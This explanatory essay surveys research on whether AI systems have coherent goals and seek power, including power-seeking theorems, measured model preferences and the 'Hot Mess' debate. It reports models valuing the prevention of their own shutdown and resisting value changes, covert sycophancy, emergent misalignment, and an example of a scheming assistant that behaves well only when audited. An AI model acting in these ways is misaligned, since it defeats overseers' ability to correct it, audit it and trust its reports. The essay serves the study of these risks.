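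Coherence affects the risk of harm because a coherent system consistently pursues the means to its ends. An assistant with circular preferences might acquire a login on Monday and trade it away on Tuesday. But coherence isn't sufficient to make a system dangerous, since a creature that only twitches also maximises a utility function and has no use for a login.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, puts the argument into mathematical form. The basic idea is to count for how many rankings of outcomes each choice is best. Suppose a robot can switch itself off, or stay on and finish in one of two rooms. There are six ways to rank these three end states without ties. Being off comes first in two of them and a room comes first in the other four, so staying on is the best choice for four of the six. With ten rooms, it is the best choice for ten elevenths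 of the rankings, or about 91%.

The theorem extends this to larger environments with the right symmetries. For any reward function, an optimal agent makes the choice that keeps more options open under at least half of the possible rearrangements of rewards among states. The theorem assumes a perfectly coherent agent, so it doesn't predict that AI systems will become coherent. It also counts every rearrangement equally, although developers train systems towards some goals and away from others.

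Even for optimal agents, the tendency to seek power has exceptions. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a situation by how well it could do from there, averaged over randomly drawn goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a choice in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for just a third of goals. This can happen when the first action leads to three destinations and the second leads more quickly to two of them. If each destination has a random value between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3. But the first action is optimal only when the third destination is the most valuable, which happens a third of the time, because otherwise the second action reaches the best destination sooner.

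### Random desires and likely desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an instrumentally rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

A simple example shows the first bias. Suppose an agent can choose outcome W for certain, outcome X for certain, or a coin toss between Y and Z, and each outcome has a random utility between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two utilities, which is less likely to be extremely high than a single utility. It is therefore the best option only 29% of the time, while each certain option is best 35% of the time. This bias is real but small, and a preference for certainty is very different from a drive to take over the world. Gallow concludes that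 these biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

Critics object to how Gallow spreads probability over desires. He treats the value of each possible world as independent of the others, but a real agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. An assistant that likes trains likes most worlds with more trains in them, and money might help bring about any of those worlds. Another objection is that he compares plans in pairs instead of asking which plan is best overall. Suppose an agent has 100 possible plans and 90 of them begin with raising money. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but there is a 90% chance that the best of the 100 begins with raising money.

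Gallow replied to his critics that he had chosen the most natural way of assigning the probabilities, and asked which other distribution he should use. That is a fair question, but the theory of rational choice can't answer it, because predicting what a trained system will seek requires knowing which desires training tends to produce.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that power would make an agent's goal more likely to come about from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Bostrom conflated the two. A lot of money would help most students do what they want, but few organise their lives around getting it. Doing so may require too much sacrifice, or the means may conflict with something else they value.

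An agent may also want power only moderately. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying every competitor, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A coherent agent that cares a little about people could therefore stop well short of destroying them if, by its own utilities, it would gain little enough from their destruction.

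Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge a different item on Bostrom's list. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. The argument works if rationality only requires an agent to serve whatever goals it has at the time. But an agent that ranks future outcomes by expected utility, like Häggström's paperclip machine, judges a change of goal by the goal it has now.

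The case for instrumental convergence is strongest for a coherent agent that also plans far ahead, has goals that resources would help it achieve, and gives little weight to anyone who obstructs it. Coherence alone doesn't give an agent the other three properties.

### Unequal lives and unwelcome truths

Current language models already show orderly preferences that their developers probably didn't intend. Mazeika and colleagues report that some models value themselves above humans and have preferences that go against particular people. In one illustrative ranking, stopping an attempt to shut the model down has a utility of 0.31, while receiving $5,000 has a utility of −0.49. They also found that more capable models were less willing to accept future changes to their values, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

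Their best-known result is that GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. The researchers inferred this ratio, which never appeared in the model's answers, by fitting a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved. They then calculated what numbers of people in different countries would have equal utility.

That step can turn a slight preference into an extreme exchange rate. Suppose the fitted utilities for saving N people from two countries are:

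U(first country) = 0.1 × ln(N) + 0.23

U(second country) = 0.1 × ln(N)

Saving one person from the first country is then worth as much to the model as saving ten from the second, because multiplying the number of lives by ten adds 0.1 × ln(10), or 0.23, to the utility. But if each outcome's utility has a spread of 0.5, the model would choose one person from the first country over one from the second only 63% of the time. The tenfold rate comes mostly from how little the model responds to the number of lives, so someone who saw only that rate would think the model was much more prejudiced than it is.

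The rates also depend on how a model interprets the question. It might treat "ten people in this country survive an illness" as news about the country's hospitals rather than as a choice about whom to save, and the outcome's utility would then include everything else the model inferred from that news. The ratios between utilities also change with the task the model is doing, so a precise rate from one kind of prompt deserves little confidence.

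Mazeika and colleagues measured mainly the coherence of these models' rankings, but an exchange rate depends on how strong a model's preferences are. The results are good evidence that a fairly orderly ranking can contain unwanted preferences, but weaker evidence of how much a model would sacrifice to satisfy them.

Wang and colleagues found an unwanted preference in choices that models had to act on. All 20 of their models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers scored this on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict who will win. A high chance of an uncomfortable truth lowered a question's score by 310 points. With everything else equal, a model would then choose a question at the comparison level about 86% of the time:

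1 / (1 + 10^(−310/400)) ≈ 0.86

Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. A tester who read only the models' answers would miss it, because the models might answer honestly whenever they did take such a question. Covert sycophancy matters most when a system decides what to work on. An assistant that reviews a company's travel spending, for example, might check every receipt except those that would embarrass the manager.

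In the same study, the researchers measured cycles instead of assuming coherence, but they used a set of 200 questions for this and a larger set of 514 to estimate the aversion. The models also labelled the questions and agreed only moderately on the labels, so the figure of 310 is rough. The aversion appeared in all 20 models, from weak to strong, so it doesn't seem to require high coherence.

### Narrow training and broad harm

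Jan Betley and colleagues found another kind of unwanted content in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not mention to the user. The trained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model gave none. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

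The experiment didn't test whether the model had acquired a coherent set of bad values, although its harmful answers covered many subjects. If a model answers a question harmfully 20% of the time, exactly one of two attempts will be harmful 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). This inconsistency could come from a model that switches between two characters, each with orderly preferences, or from one with no settled preferences. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparisons between many outcomes.

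Africa and Mani's consistency training made the harmful behaviour less common in 2026, so it may not be very stable. They didn't test whether the models' preferences were coherent either. Narrow training can evidently change what a model says on many subjects, but none of these experiments showed that coherence was the cause.

### How models' errors vary

*The Hot Mess of AI* examines whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. Its measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts.

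Suppose a question has three possible answers and A is correct. The correct answer can be written as (1, 0, 0). If a model answers A half the time and B half the time, its average answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so its squared bias is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2, which averages to 1 over all attempts. The remaining 0.5 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 50%. The same method gives:

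| Answers over many attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| A 50%, B 25%, C 25% | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 | 62.5% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

The most accurate model in the table has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure describes the kind of error, not the amount. The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the measure, but the simpler version used here gives similar patterns.

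The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being modified. They usually asked each question at least 30 times.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning in every setting. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. When the reasoning was longer than usual, the errors were less consistent, although accuracy was about the same. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but this doesn't prove that reasoning itself makes a model erratic. A long argument may justify more of the available answers than a short one, in which case the difference comes partly from the questions.

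Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models' ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

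A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it more, because averaging divides the variance by the number of attempts without changing the bias. In the third row of the table, averaging five attempts would cut the variance from 0.625 to 0.125 and the error-incoherence from 62.5% to 25%. A system that acts in the world often can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

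The researchers conclude from these results that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their summary of *The Hot Mess of AI*, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about developers training systems to pursue badly chosen goals, and think this problem becomes relatively more important.

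### Whether varying errors reveal anything about goals

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputes this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 100%, yet it almost never makes a mistake. He asks why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals against people's interests. He also argues that increasing model size usually left error-incoherence unchanged or reduced it, and that the paper overemphasized the exceptions.

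Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that such a model would be in a much better position than one with consistent errors. If it pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would probably differ from one attempt to the next. Secret scheming would show up as bias, because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. He conceded that the effect of model size was complicated, but called the effect of task length extremely robust. The researchers revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Another reply on their behalf suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency" and acknowledged that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence.

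Sohl-Dickstein is right about scheming that the tests can detect. A schemer that behaves well during testing is harder. Suppose a travel assistant books the wrong trip in 1% of audited cases, at random, but always books the airline's choice when nobody is auditing. The method in the table gives these results:

| Cases tested | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| audited only | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |
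| one audited and one unaudited | 2.0002 | 0.0198 | 1% |

A tester who saw only the audited cases would conclude that the assistant's few mistakes were accidents. As RobertM said in the discussion of his essay, schemers could look both incoherent and friendly while someone was measuring them.

An AI's errors can also vary while its goal stays the same. An assistant that always tries to earn the largest commission, but often miscalculates it, will book different trips on different attempts. In the same discussion, a commenter observed that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random, so a perfect player could score as highly incoherent. But a broken program that gives the same answer to everything has an error-incoherence of zero, even though it has no goal.

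Varied errors still provide weak evidence about a system's goals. A commenter who defended the paper argued that a very capable system with a fixed but wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it, and so would have no reason to vary its behaviour. If capable systems mostly fail in varied ways, that counts somewhat against the idea that they have such goals. The evidence is more direct when the question is about what a model wants. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on almost every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a firm wish to stay on. This provides little evidence about later models whose developers train them to work steadily for long periods.

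A system that lacks coherence can also do harm, and with great resources it can do more damage than a coherent system with very few. Another commenter thought Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable.

### Trusting an agent whose values don't fit together

Ajayi and colleagues give a reason to want AI systems to be coherent, even if incoherence sometimes limits the harm that bad aims can do. They argue that trusting another agent requires confidence that its values are coherent as well as reasonable, meaning acceptable in a society whose members disagree about many things. If an agent's choices don't fit together, people can't use them to predict what it will do next, even if every choice they checked was reasonable. Ajayi and colleagues therefore think coherence is probably necessary for trusting an autonomous system in situations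 unlike those in its training.

This matters because testers can examine only a small share of the situations a system will meet. Suppose a tester finds that the travel assistant accepts a one-hour delay to save a customer £100. If its preferences are coherent and it treats time and money the same way throughout, she can infer that it would also accept a half-hour delay for the same saving. But if improving a trip sometimes makes the assistant less likely to choose it, as Ajayi and colleagues often found in language models, she would have to test each case separately.

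The inference requires more than the axioms of expected utility theory, which allow an agent to treat "the train while audited" and "the train while unaudited" as different outcomes. A perfectly coherent assistant could therefore follow the customer's ranking in every test and the airline's ranking afterwards. The tester needs to know which differences matter to the assistant, and she can't learn that from its coherence alone. Even an assistant whose behavior she can fully predict may reliably overcharge people.

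People may also be able to trust an agent that isn't fully coherent. An agent trained to have no preference about when people shut it down violates completeness, but its owner could still rely on it if that gap in its preferences were stable and she knew where it was. She could also limit the damage from choices she can't predict, for example by capping what the assistant may spend on each trip. Such limits are harder to write for an assistant with broader tasks, so its owner has to depend more on knowing what it prefers.
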